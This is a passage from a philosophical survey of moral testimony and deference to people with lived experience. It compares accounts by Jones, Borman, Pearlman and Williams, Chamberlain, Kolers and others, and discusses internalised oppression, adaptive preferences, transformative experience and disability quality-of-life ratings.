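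Jones seems right about Peter, but Wiland's distinction is still useful, because a speaker may deserve trust about whether something is wrong but not about how to respond to it. Suppose an applicant makes occasional jokes about women drivers. Peter may have excellent reason to believe the women that this is sexist, and still wonder whether it is bad enough to refuse the man a room, since their ability to recognize sexism doesn't guarantee that they can judge how serious it is.

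### Borman on speaking for oneself

Borman (2020), in *First-Personal Moral Testimony*, thinks moral testimony looks suspicious because philosophers have concentrated on the wrong sort, third-personal testimony, such as a friend's opinion that eating meat is wrong. He is interested in claims that people can naturally make in the first person, such as "that's demeaning to me" or "to us". According to Chamberlain, Borman's examples include Native Americans saying whether a team name like the Washington Redskins is offensive, and women who wear headscarves or veils saying whether a public ban would free or oppress them.

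One of Borman's reasons is that people are best placed to assess their own interests. The other is that the testimony of the people who live under a moral rule is part of what makes it legitimate. Contractualists hold, roughly, that a rule is legitimate if those people could agree to it. In the hypothetical version of this theory, a philosopher can work out by herself what they would agree to. Borman objects that the philosopher can't treat their testimony as mere information for her private deliberation. For example, a landlord who wants to ban cooking after 9 p.m. may correctly predict that none of his tenants would mind, but if they are entitled to a say, he still has to ask them.

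Borman holds that everyone owes this kind of deference to everyone whose experience differs from their own. A prison officer and a prisoner each have to accept some things on the other's word. Borman agrees with Jones that marginalised people have no general advantage. Chamberlain thinks Borman underestimates them, and points out that the speakers in Borman's examples all seem to belong to groups that suffer discrimination. These examples are weak evidence for Chamberlain's view. People seldom need persuading to believe a judge who says that someone insulted her, so a philosopher arguing that first-personal testimony deserves more attention will naturally choose speakers whom others ignore.

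Chamberlain's other objection is better. It concerns a case in which men complain that they are losing jobs to women through unjust discrimination, and the women deny that it is unjust. If experience gives both groups equal authority, Borman seems unable to say whom to believe. Chamberlain would trust the women, because they know how the change relates to a long history of exclusion, while the men may be upset partly because they are not used to losing. Borman could reply that the men have authority over whether losing the jobs hurt them, but not over whether it was unjust, which also depends on how the employer chose. Neither group can settle that from its own experience. But the same limit then applies to "that's demeaning to me", which is partly a claim about what somebody else has done.

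### Pearlman and Williams on respect

Borman says little about what makes a particular speaker credible. Pearlman and Williams say that a hearer has good epistemic reason to believe a speaker, meaning a reason that has to do with truth, when three conditions hold:

1. The hearer justifiably believes that the speaker has more relevant expertise about the claim.
2. The hearer has no good overriding reason against the claim.
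3. The hearer should trust the speaker on this subject.

The expertise need not be great. If a passenger falls ill on a plane with no doctor on board, a flight attendant may follow a vet's instructions, because the vet knows more than she does. Similarly, someone who uses a mobility scooter knows more than most people about which buildings are accessible. The second condition requires a *good* reason against the claim, and Pearlman and Williams warn against reasons such as "you're just emotional".

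The third condition comes from Richard Moran's theory of testimony, on which a speaker who assures someone of something takes responsibility for its truth, much as someone who makes a promise takes responsibility for keeping it. A hearer who accepts the assurance treats the matter as settled unless something new comes up, and can rightly feel betrayed if it turns out to be false. The "should" in this condition can be moral as well as epistemic, so a hearer can't escape the condition by withholding trust out of prejudice. In practice, the condition rules out few speakers. Applying it to marginalised people, Pearlman and Williams say that once the first two conditions hold, the assurance itself gives the hearer the reason to trust.

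The argument so far permits the owner to believe the customer. Pearlman and Williams argue that she also has a duty to do so, drawing on two kinds of respect that the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977. Appraisal respect is respect for someone's merits, and recognition respect is treating someone as a person with moral standing. If all three conditions hold and the owner still doesn't believe the customer, she either fails to appreciate what the customer knows or treats them as someone who can't make moral claims on her. A long history of people ignoring marginalised speakers makes each new refusal worse. Pearlman and Williams allow that the epistemic reason and the moral reason might each be insufficient alone, but they think the two together create a duty, which stronger considerations can override.

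One objection is that disbelief can be respectful. A jury may find a witness honest, listen to her carefully and still not be convinced. This isn't a serious problem for Pearlman and Williams, because they appeal to respect only when the hearer already has good reason to believe the speaker and no good reason not to. A more awkward case for them is an owner who suspends judgement about every complaint, whoever makes it, until she has looked into it herself. They say that such a general sceptic lives an epistemically and socially impoverished life. That may be so, but she hasn't singled out the customer for doubt, and it is hard to see why her caution insults the customer. The argument from respect is strongest against hearers who would have believed the same claim from somebody else.

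The duty also covers fewer people than the three conditions do. Pearlman and Williams defend it only where the speaker belongs to a marginalised group, the hearer doesn't, and the testimony is about marginalised experience. By "marginalised" they mean oppressed by a combination of individuals, institutions and wider social structures. The patient who has been through two rounds of chemotherapy may meet all three conditions, so her oncologist has good reason to believe her about what they were like. But unless she also belongs to such a group, the argument about historical disregard doesn't establish that he has a duty to believe her.

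### Acting without believing

Pearlman and Williams make a separate case for acting on testimony that one doesn't believe. They start from the general reason to do what is right. Because everyone has moral blind spots, a person whose kind and tactful friend tells her to let others talk more should probably do so, even if she hadn't noticed a problem. They add that a hearer's actions affect her relationship with the speaker. Ignoring a trustworthy friend's word shows the friend that she didn't take it seriously, and if the speaker is marginalised, she may also go on causing the harm that the speaker warned her about.

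In Pearlman and Williams's most difficult example, a woman tells a friend that a high school teacher molested her. The woman has lied about a related matter before, so the friend doesn't have good enough reason to believe her. Pearlman and Williams still think it would be wrong for the friend to act as if nothing had happened. The friend should offer comfort and support, and warn the woman if a film they plan to watch contains sexual violence. This is only partial deference, which their account allows because it treats action as a matter of degree, unlike belief.

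This seems to be good advice, though how much of it is deference is debatable. Someone who gives the warning because the story may well be true is responding to a risk, and she might do the same after hearing only a rumour. The example is also persuasive partly because none of these actions harms the teacher. If the woman wanted her friend to tell the teacher's employer that he was guilty, the friend's doubts would matter a great deal. Acting without believing is therefore easiest to justify when a mistake would do little harm, as with the café sign, and harder to justify when it would harm somebody else, like the applicants to Peter's house.

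### Philosophers as hearers

Chamberlain thinks Pearlman and Williams are right about ordinary conversation. He argues that the duty also holds for philosophers at work, even though they are supposed to take a critical stance.

Chamberlain argues that an outsider can usually tell that someone belongs to a marginalised group, but not how the many injustices in that person's life make each other worse. A small deprivation may therefore look trivial to the outsider when it isn't. He considers whether Nick, the prisoner who never got a boiled egg, merely prompted him to work out the injustice for himself. He decides that Nick did more than that, because he still can't fully explain why it was unjust. He suspects that the staff had sensible reasons for not serving boiled eggs, such as the difficulty of cooking them safely in a prison kitchen, and he can only guess how humiliating it is to go without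 them for years.

A philosopher might prefer to ask marginalised people for their reasons and examine those in the usual way. Pearlman and Williams think marginalised people can generally give reasons, but Chamberlain doubts it, because sometimes nobody has yet developed the concepts a speaker would need. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people often condemned offensive but harmless acts, could not say why, and refused to change their minds. Chamberlain concludes that people often feel that something is wrong before they can explain it, so a philosopher who waits for an explanation may miss a real injustice.

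Haidt's results are a risky foundation for this argument. If people firmly condemn harmless acts and can't say why, some firm moral feelings may not respond to any wrong. Chamberlain notes that the findings are controversial and turns to the historical record. He says that disabled people, not philosophers, recognised the wrongs in institutional care and developed the language for describing them. That is better evidence, because it concerns judgements that many people outside the group came to share.

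He wants philosophers to set up long-term projects with marginalised people, start by trusting that the injustices they report exist, and then investigate them together. The philosophers may find that their trust was misplaced, so the deference is more provisional than in Pearlman and Williams's account, where the hearer should not look for evidence against the speaker. He adds that philosophers must make sure their partners also benefit from the work, which may mean helping to change the conditions those partners live in.

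In *Should Political Philosophers Attend to Victim Testimony?*, Engelstad argues that political philosophers should attend to what victims say and let it inform their theories, but don't have to accept it as it stands. Engelstad uses "victim" to mean anyone subjected to oppressive social structures. This requirement is weaker than deference.

Engelstad also gives much less weight to respect. Ignoring victims can be a testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving speakers less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. But nobody can attend to everything, and Engelstad follows the philosopher Kristie Dotson in holding that ignorance is unjust only when it does harm. On this view, philosophers do no wrong by not listening to victims if listening would not have changed their theories. The moral case for listening becomes stronger only when there is reason to think that victims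 know something the theories lack. This raises a problem for anyone who thinks that failing to listen is disrespectful whatever the hearer would have learned, though a person who goes unheard might reasonably object to being ignored as well as to bad theories.

Engelstad thinks victims do often know something that theorists don't, for reasons much like the ones standpoint theorists give. For example, victims need concepts for discussing their shared problems, and other people have little incentive to develop such concepts. Like Toole, Engelstad doesn't think experience is enough, and prefers testimony that people have worked through together in consciousness-raising or political groups. Members of these groups have a practical reason to get things right, because a mistaken analysis of their oppression could make their campaign fail.

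Engelstad argues that victims can contribute to a general theory of a perfectly just society, as well as help to expose particular injustices. The supporting example is John Rawls, whose theory of justice critics have faulted for overlooking injustice within the family. The critics found this gap by examining actual inequalities between men and women, and Engelstad doubts that more armchair reflection would have revealed it. The example shows that theorists of justice need to know about real injustices. It is weaker evidence that they need to hear about them from victims, since a theorist could also learn about domestic violence from a survey. But a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask about, and they may not think of a wrong that doesn't yet have a name.

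### Deference in political solidarity

Someone who joins a campaign against an injustice she doesn't suffer may owe deference for a different reason. Woods and Hobbs (2023), in *The Normative Demand for Deference in Political Solidarity*, describe a dilemma for such allies, who risk siding with the oppressors if they stay neutral but may crowd out the people they want to help if they speak or act for them. Many activists and theorists respond that allies should take part but let people with lived experience lead.

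Woods and Hobbs give the example of a university strike in which young academics on insecure contracts ask professors with decades of job security to support them. A professor may feel that the university isn't such a bad place to work. The demand for deference implies that she should treat this feeling with caution, keep it to herself and not cross the picket line.

Woods and Hobbs think that by listening, allies learn things they probably couldn't learn otherwise and bear witness to what the speakers have suffered. They think an ally owes this attention even if she could get the same knowledge elsewhere, because an injustice is worse when nobody will hear about it. They disagree with Engelstad, who finds no injustice in ignoring testimony that would have changed nothing.

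Avery Kolers, whose 2016 theory of solidarity Woods and Hobbs discuss, asks allies to defer only in their actions. He thinks individual conscience is a poor guide in such matters, so allies should do what the leaders of a struggle ask, almost regardless of whether they agree. They should decide whom to follow by asking who is worst off. Kolers doesn't treat the oppressed as experts, partly because experts disagree and allies would then have to choose between them. Woods and Hobbs object that his view amounts to telling people "I will stand with you, but I do not listen to you".

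Kolers's view makes sense for someone who has already joined. A union member who thinks a strike is badly timed may still be bound by the vote, because a union whose members each follow their own judgement can't achieve much. The view is less helpful to someone still deciding whether to join. Woods and Hobbs imagine an adviser who says that justice to the students requires a lecturer to break the strike. They think it would seem a failure for the lecturer not to assess that claim for herself, and the adviser could be worse off than she is and still be wrong.

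Woods and Hobbs also worry about the burden on speakers. They cite Diana Meyers, who wrote about the strain on victims of human rights abuses when academics, journalists and charities keep asking for their stories. They therefore recommend that allies, especially those who live far away, turn to books, films and podcasts in which people have already told their stories. This advice is considerate, but allies can follow it without deferring to anyone, because a reader can read a refugee's memoir attentively without accepting any moral claim in it.

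### The accounts compared

| Account | Who should defer to whom | On what | Why | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Outsiders, to members of unjustly undervalued groups | Experiences that come with belonging to the group | Outsiders lack the speaker's emotional history | Ill will, an uninformed speaker, good contrary evidence |
| Jones | Anyone, to a person they have reason to trust | Moral claims the speaker judges better | The speaker's competence and richer experience | Loss of the reasons for trust |
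| Borman | Everyone, to people whose experience differs | Claims such as "that's demeaning to me" | People know their own interests, and legitimate rules need their say | The claim goes beyond the speaker's own case |
| Pearlman and Williams | Outsiders, to members of marginalised groups | Their marginalised experience | Greater expertise, together with respect | Good reason to doubt the speaker or the claim; action may still be due |
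| Chamberlain | The same, including philosophers at work | The same | Insiders know how harms combine | Signs of malice or prejudice, or the results of joint inquiry |
| Engelstad | Political philosophers should attend to victims | Injustices that theorists may miss | Theories are otherwise open to bias | Nothing cancels the duty to attend, but philosophers may reject a claim |
| Woods and Hobbs | Allies, to people with lived experience | The injustice and how to respond to it | Knowledge and bearing witness | Left open where speakers disagree |
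| Kolers | Allies, to the worst off who lead a struggle | What to do | Equal status, and distrust of one's own conscience | Very little, once the ally has chosen a side |

### What they imply for Peter

Most of these accounts suggest that Peter was wrong to move out over the vetoes, but for different reasons. Jones thinks he had good reason to trust these particular women. Thomas would presumably start from the fact that the women are describing something women go through, and would want Peter to listen more than he argues. On Pearlman and Williams's account, Peter owes the women belief because he has no good reason to reject the charge. If a man is bad at recognising sexism, his failure to see it is little evidence that it is absent. Chamberlain agrees that Peter should believe them, and cites a later article by Wiland for the idea that refusing could seem unjust, disrespectful or self-centred.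 Kolers could tell Peter to support the vetoes whatever he privately thinks, since Peter says he wants to oppose sexism, but that would not remove the scruple that made him leave.

Borman's account fits Peter's case less well. "These men are sexist" is a claim about the men, and the women can't simply turn it into a claim about themselves. They could say that living with a certain applicant would be demeaning to them, and Peter should then take their word for much of that. But he would still need the kind of reason Jones describes to trust their judgment of the applicant's character.

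Jones's reason seems the best one for Peter, because it explains why he should believe these women on this subject without committing him to believing every woman who makes such a charge. It also applies if the warning comes instead from the man who has handled harassment complaints for ten years. Pearlman and Williams can say that Peter has good reason to trust this man, but the duty they describe doesn't apply, because he isn't speaking from marginalised experience.

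Chamberlain suggests another version of the case, in which the women repeatedly accuse only non-white men. They are still better than Peter at recognising sexism, but he knows the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators. Chamberlain thinks Peter should perhaps suspend belief and look into the accusations further. Jones could agree, because the pattern is evidence about how the women judge. Kolers would find this case harder, since his method requires Peter to work out whether the women or the applicants are worse off, and the answer wouldn't tell him whether the charge was true.

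In every version of the case, Peter was worried about the applicants, but only Borman's account clearly requires him to hear from them as well. If a rejected man says the charge humiliated him, he is speaking about his own experience, and Peter should accept that it did. But a man can feel humiliated by a true charge, so Peter could believe him and still have good reason to believe the women.

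## When those with the experience disagree or may be mistaken

According to the fourth premise, hearers can identify people who have had an experience and can rely on what they say about it. Suppose that the day after the café owner takes down her sign, a second non-binary customer tells her they loved the mermaid and she ought to put it back. Both customers have the experience the owner lacks, but they can't both be right about what she ought to do. People can be mistaken even when nobody contradicts them, because an experience that teaches someone a lot may also distort their judgement.

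### Internalised oppression and trauma

People who live among others who look down on them sometimes come to share that view. Pearlman and Williams give the example of a gay man who sincerely says that his attraction to men is morally reprehensible and that gay people should live heterosexual lives. They think a straight hearer should find out what other gay people say, even if the man's sincerity and marginalised experience seem to create a duty to believe him. If he contradicts a consensus among them, the hearer should suspend belief and look further. If members of a group broadly agree about some aspect of their experience, Pearlman and Williams think internalised oppression probably isn't distorting their view much.

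This check works for the gay man today, but it might have failed in 1950, when the law punished gay men, doctors called them ill, and many may have felt the same shame. A group is most likely to agree on a mistaken view of itself where its oppression has been most successful. So it also matters how people reached their view. If a man's family would disown him for saying anything else, his word is weak evidence, and so is the word of a hundred men in his position. Boey claims only that oppressed people are often in a better position to *become* moral experts on their oppression, which allows that many haven't.

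Outsiders can misuse the idea of internalised oppression, though. A man who disapproves of headscarves can say that any woman who defends hers has absorbed her oppressors' opinions, and then no woman could prove him wrong. He needs evidence besides her disagreement with him.

Trauma raises a similar problem. A woman who has suffered sexual harassment at work may hear a sexual meaning in a harmless comment about her clothes. Pearlman and Williams accept that trauma often distorts people's judgement, but they don't think a traumatic past is enough to cancel the duty to defer. If it were, hearers would have to discount most of what refugees say about war. They require a more specific reason for doubt, such as that the speaker has post-traumatic stress disorder and has lost her memory of the event she is describing. They add that trauma teaches some people to see more clearly, and that comfortable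 people have distortions of their own. For example, some white people can't accept any suggestion that their community is racist.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò is less hopeful about what suffering teaches. In his 2021 essay "Being-in-the-Room Privilege", he calls pain a poor teacher and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". Táíwò may have different claims in mind from Pearlman and Williams. The man whose interrogators kept him awake for a week may describe that week accurately and still, years later, hear a threat in a police officer's routine question. His trauma gives a listener little reason to doubt his account of the week, but some reason to ask exactly what the officer said.

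### Adaptation to bad conditions

People who can't escape a bad situation often lower their expectations until it seems tolerable. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were some of the poorest and worst-treated people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier than the men. More probably, they had learned to expect so little that they didn't think their health worth complaining about.

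This case is troubling because the widows were reporting on their own condition, where a speaker seems to have the most authority. But it is convincing only because there are other reasons to think their health was bad. Without them, a hearer who is told that someone is content has no more reason to suspect adaptation than to believe her.

### Being glad about a life one would not have chosen

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes another way honest and sensible people can mislead a hearer. Cecile can't imagine being a parent, so she asks her friends with children whether parenthood has made their lives better. They tell her they are very glad to have had children. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable but may be no evidence for Cecile. A mother loves her son, and he would not exist if she hadn't become a parent. That gives her a good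 reason to be glad she did, even if her life has gone worse as a result. Cecile has no son to love, so she doesn't have this reason.

The mistake is easiest to see in Harman's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. The girl correctly predicts that she would love the child and would not wish it away, and concludes that she should conceive now. In an earlier article, Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a principle that might seem to support her:

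*If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the matter, she should prefer it now.*

The principle gives the right answer for a student deciding whether to study for an exam or watch a film. She will be glad tomorrow that she studied because passing matters more than the film, which is already true tonight. The principle gives the wrong answer for the girl, because she doesn't yet have the love that would make her glad. Harman also shows that such reasoning can contradict itself. Parents of a deaf baby may be deciding whether to choose a cochlear implant, a surgical device that gives some hearing. Whichever they choose, they will come to love the deaf or hearing adult their child becomes and be glad of their choice. If future gladness settled the matter, they should both choose the implant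 and refuse it.

Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. A woman who had a child as a teenager may say that she wouldn't change anything and also that nobody should do what she did. Another may have thought about what she gained and lost through motherhood and how she would otherwise have lived, and concluded that it was better for her. Cecile can learn from the second woman even if Cecile never manages to imagine motherhood. Harman advises asking speakers for their reasons. If a mother's main reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have had her son, Cecile should give her answer less weight.

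This is good advice, but it doesn't fully support Harman's optimism. She shows that parents can compare the two lives, but not how many do so when a friend asks. She also mentions that each speaker has lived only one of the lives, and that people tend to belittle or idealise what they missed. Cecile should therefore ask people who never had children the same questions, as Harman suggests, while remembering that they are attached to their lives too.

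The same caution applies to judgements about whether someone was wronged. A former prisoner who met his wife through a prison education charity may be sincerely glad that he went to prison, but his gladness is not evidence about whether he deserved his sentence.

### When an experience changes a person's standards

The parents Harman describes can separate their love for a child from their judgement about what makes a life go well. Some experiences may change that judgement too, and Paul argues in *The Paradox of Empathy* that this creates a problem for anyone trying to assess those experiences.

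Paul starts from the ordinary idea that open-minded people should consider evidence against their beliefs. When someone's testimony depends on an unfamiliar experience, the natural way to assess it is to imagine having that experience from her point of view. But if the experience changes people deeply, imagining it accurately could change the listener too.

She illustrates this with a version of the story of Ulysses and the Sirens in which nobody knows whether the Sirens' song is harmful. People who have heard it say it is beautiful and has given their lives deeper meaning. People who haven't heard it think it has corrupted the listeners so badly that they can't see what they have lost. No neutral observer can decide who is right. Ulysses wants to know what the song would teach him, but he is afraid of becoming someone whom ordinary life can never satisfy. He can't safely find out by imagining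 the song, because imagining it accurately would have the same effect as hearing it.

Paul finds two paradoxes here. People committed to truth must be open to new evidence, but receiving it may change how they evaluate evidence. If they are also committed to compassion, they must understand others from the inside, but doing so may change how they make moral judgements. Her main example is an atheist who refuses to try out a believer's point of view because he fears it would damage his ability to reason. The believer could refuse the atheist's for the same reason. Paul concludes that such closed-mindedness can be rational, and says she finds this repugnant but has no good argument against it.

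A hearer who takes a speaker's word still has to decide whether to trust her, even though he doesn't have to imagine anything, so deference may not avoid the paradox. For example, a man might come home from a war convinced that civilian life is trivial. He thinks the war helped him see clearly, while his old friends think it damaged him. Each side relies on standards that the other rejects, so a friend can't safely defer to him merely because he was there.

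Most cases of deference are easier than this. A patient who has been through two rounds of chemotherapy may still want what she wanted before, such as time with her grandchildren, but know more about what the treatment does to that time. Comparing people who are still in a condition with people who have left it can also help. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues reported that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, rated life with one lower than people who still had one. Both groups had the experience, so either at least one group was misjudging it or they were judging it by different standards. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have persuaded themselves that it wasn't so bad. Such evidence doesn't resolve Paul's paradox, but it can show a hearer when experience alone doesn't settle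 the question.

### How patients and the public rate the same condition

Disability is the best test of these worries because researchers have compared what disabled people say about their lives with what others expect. Some of the comparisons come from health economics. Economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply the years a patient gains by a number for the quality of those years, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

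In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Norman Boyd and colleagues reported in 1990 that people with colostomies rated life with one at 0.92, while people without one rated it at about 0.80. But a 2006 meta-analysis by Maria Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference overall between patients and the public, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout found that patients gave somewhat higher ratings on some measures.

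These differences can affect who gets treated, and using patients' ratings doesn't always favour patients. On Sackett and Torrance's figures, keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 3.9 QALYs by the public's rating and 5.6 by the patients' own. But giving a dialysis patient ten years of full health adds 6.1 QALYs by the public's rating and only 4.4 by the patients'. A health service that accepts patients' ratings therefore has more reason to keep them alive but less reason to pay for a cure.

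Health authorities disagree about whose ratings to use. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the body that advises the health service in England and Wales recommends the public's, while its Swedish counterpart prefers those of people who have the condition. The paper reviews 82 articles that argue for one side or the other. People who favour patients' ratings say that patients know what the condition is like. They also say that the public focuses on what a sick person has lost, forgets the parts of life that illness doesn't affect, and thinks about the shock of becoming ill instead of the years that follow. Those who favour the public's ratings point out that taxpayers fund the treatment and that patients have an interest in the result.

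Both sides also appeal to adaptation. One says the public fails to foresee it, and the other says it distorts patients' judgement. They can both be right, because "adaptation" covers several different changes, which Helgesson and colleagues list. A paralysed cyclist may take up wheelchair racing, and people often become much better at using the abilities they still have. Neither change involves self-deception, and an outsider who ignores them is wrong about what the life contains. But people may also give up goals they can no longer reach, or train themselves to be happy with whatever they can get. Those changes look more like sour grapes, though they can also be wise.

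In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues tested the suspicion that patients merely use words such as "happy" more loosely than healthy people do, or remember only their better days. They gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood several times a day for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis expected a much worse mood. This suggests that the public's low ratings partly reflect a failure to imagine patients' lives accurately, although mood is only part of what makes a life go well. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, still describe the reasons for the gap between public and patient ratings as poorly understood.

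### The disability paradox and the physicians' survey

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger gave the gap its best-known name in their 1999 article "The Disability Paradox". They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders assume such people live miserably. Both the people who rated their lives as good and those who rated them as poor explained their answers by the balance between body, mind and spirit, and by their relationships with the people around them.

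The study shows that many disabled people don't share the common view of their lives, but it doesn't show that disabled people are as satisfied as everyone else. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people, and nearly half of those with the more serious disabilities did not call their lives good. Any such study also leaves out people who have died or are too ill to be interviewed.

*Physicians' perceptions of people with disability* (Iezzoni et al., 2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), 82.4 per cent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. Only 40.7 per cent were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care, and 56.5 per cent strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices.

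These answers may reflect prejudice, as the researchers worry. Physicians also mostly meet disabled people when those people are ill, so they may have a gloomy picture of the rest of their patients' lives. Or some physicians may have been thinking of how society treats disabled people. *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness* notes that disabled adults in the United States are almost twice as likely as others to be unemployed or in the lowest income brackets, or to put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. A physician who knows this could say that disabled people's quality of life is worse on average without thinking that disability itself makes a life bad.

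The physicians' answers don't strictly contradict Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews either. If 54 per cent of disabled people and 80 per cent of others had good lives, most disabled people would be doing well and the physicians would still be right about the average. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on conflicts over end-of-life care, includes a much clearer contradiction. Only 18 per cent of medical professionals imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of people who had one were glad. The article credits these figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, but they seem to come from a 1994 survey of emergency care staff by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues. The staff were predicting how they would feel, and they were probably wrong. A doctor who makes the same mistake may advise a newly paralysed patient that life isn't worth prolonging.

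### Barnes on dismissing contentment as adaptation

A sceptic may accept all these reports as sincere and reply that disabled people have adapted, as the widows in Bengal did. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues against this reply in *The Minority Body* (2016). She holds that having a disability is a way of being different from most people that doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although it can make particular things harder and an unjust society can make it much worse. Her argument about testimony can be set out in four steps:

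1. A preference is adaptive, in the sense that discredits it, only if the person has come to be content with something that really is worse than the alternatives.
2. To dismiss disabled people's contentment as adaptive, the sceptic therefore has to know already that disability makes their lives worse.
3. Whether disability does that is the question their testimony was supposed to help answer.
4. So the sceptic can't use adaptation to set the testimony aside without assuming his own conclusion.

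Barnes also compares disability with being gay in a prejudiced society. Gay people there face difficulties that straight people don't, but many say they are happy to be gay. Few philosophers would now explain this away as making the best of a bad situation, so they need a reason for treating what disabled people say differently. The fact that disability seems obviously bad to nondisabled people is not a good reason, since being gay once seemed just as obviously bad to most straight people.

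The argument shows that the reports shouldn't be dismissed automatically, but it doesn't prove that they are correct. A sceptic could still find independent evidence against some of them, as Sen did with the widows. The sceptic might point to constant pain, which people complain about even after living with it for decades. But each condition would need its own evidence, because deafness, paralysis and chronic pain have little in common beyond being called disabilities.

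Harman criticises deaf adults who argue that because they are glad to have grown up deaf, their lives are no worse than hearing lives. That inference is weak, but a hearing adult who infers from her own gladness that hearing lives are better makes the same mistake. Neither has lived the other life, so if attachment to one's own life is a reason to question the deaf speaker further, it is also a reason for the hearing listener to question herself.

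### Survivors who judge others harshly

People who have come through a hardship may know a lot about it and still be poor judges of others who are going through it. Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported five studies of this in 2015. In one, participants in a plunge into icy Lake Michigan read about a man who lost his nerve and withdrew. Those who read about him a week after their plunge felt less compassion and more contempt for him than those who read about him beforehand. In another, participants read about a man who couldn't find work and began selling drugs. Those who had overcome unemployment judged him more harshly than those who were currently unemployed or had never been.

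When participants read about a bullied teenager, those who had been bullied themselves felt more compassion for him than others did if he was coping well, but less if he lashed out violently. The researchers think that people remember getting through an ordeal but forget how hard it was, so they underestimate its difficulty. Yet in the last study, 99 of 112 people predicted that a teacher who had been bullied would be more compassionate towards a teenager who lashed out than a teacher who hadn't.

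So the manager whose pregnant employee is sick could be misled by a colleague who worked through her own sickness ten years ago. She may sincerely say that it is unpleasant but manageable, and he may trust her more than the employee because she no longer has anything to gain. He would do better to ask someone who is sick now, or someone who had to stop working. But the studies measured how survivors judged a person who failed, not how accurately survivors describe their own experience, so they don't show that survivors are usually bad witnesses.

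### Who is there to ask

People can defer only to those they can hear from, and Táíwò argues that this makes the usual practice of deference unreliable. His essay begins with a white woman he calls Helen, who had given up a writing project because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor who grew up in a comfortable Nigerian American community. American immigration rules had favoured educated people like those around him, so he did not share the experience of most Black Americans, let alone that of most Black people elsewhere.

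Táíwò argues that somebody who reaches a seminar, a newspaper or a committee has usually had advantages that most of their group lacks. When others in the room defer to this person, they may feel that they have listened to the oppressed, although the people with the most at stake are absent. Táíwò also thinks that deference can let powerful people hand over responsibility for problems they ought to help solve. He would prefer them to help build institutions through which the people outside the room can act. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents knew that their water looked and smelled wrong but needed laboratory tests to prove that it was poisonous, so they worked with scientists.

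The same problem affects less privileged settings. Chamberlain heard about the boiled eggs from Nick because Nick had joined a philosophy course, and men who couldn't read well or had lost their privileges were probably less likely to be there. Pearlman and Williams concede that their theory doesn't address how some people come to be heard and others don't. They reply that a hearer should believe a well-off Black colleague about the discrimination she has met but shouldn't take her experience to represent that of all Black people, and they add a duty to seek out other members of the group. That seems right, but a duty to look for unheard people is much more demanding than a duty to believe a customer who happens to speak up, and it is harder to tell when someone has fulfilled it.

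Seeking people out can also do harm. Emmalon Davis argued in 2016 that giving people too much credibility because of their identity can be an injustice, just as giving them too little can. As Pearlman and Williams summarise her view, others value such speakers only for their information, assume they share the experiences of everyone else in their group, and want to hear from them on no other subject. These speakers may also feel that they have to answer for the whole group. The only Black student in a seminar may therefore resent everyone turning to her as soon as slavery comes up, even if they believe everything she says.

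Nora Berenstain described a related wrong in the same year, which she called epistemic exploitation. It occurs when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. The work is tiring and rarely paid or even noticed, and the listener often responds with doubt. Refusing is hard because it risks looking hostile. Pearlman and Williams conclude that testimony should be voluntary and that outsiders should educate themselves. However, this advice makes Táíwò's problem worse, because a hearer who relies on volunteers and published books will mostly hear from people with the time and confidence to speak and the connections to get published. Researchers can reduce the conflict by paying people for their time and making it easy to decline, but someone like the café owner can't do much more than read widely and remember that some people's accounts are missing.

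### What to do when speakers disagree

Pearlman and Williams offer guidance for hearers who get conflicting testimony:

- **One speaker contradicts a consensus in the group.** The hearer should at least suspend belief in what the speaker says, and may go as far as deferring to the consensus.
- **There is no consensus, and the speakers seem equally trustworthy.** The duty to defer to any one of them lapses. The hearer should suspend belief or investigate, and use her own judgement about how to act.
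- **One speaker is better placed than another.** The hearer may still have to defer to that one. The other may have internalised some of the oppression, may not have thought much about how certain treatment affects her, or may have a history that makes her less vulnerable to it.
- **One speaker agrees with what the hearer already thought.** The hearer isn't deferring if she picks that speaker for this reason. She is using a marginalised person to win an argument.

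The third rule can easily undermine the fourth, because a hearer who wants to keep her opinion can always decide that the speakers who disagree with her haven't thought about it enough. She should therefore decide what makes a speaker better placed to judge before she knows which side each speaker is on. Agreement among speakers also counts for less if they all got their opinion from the same source.

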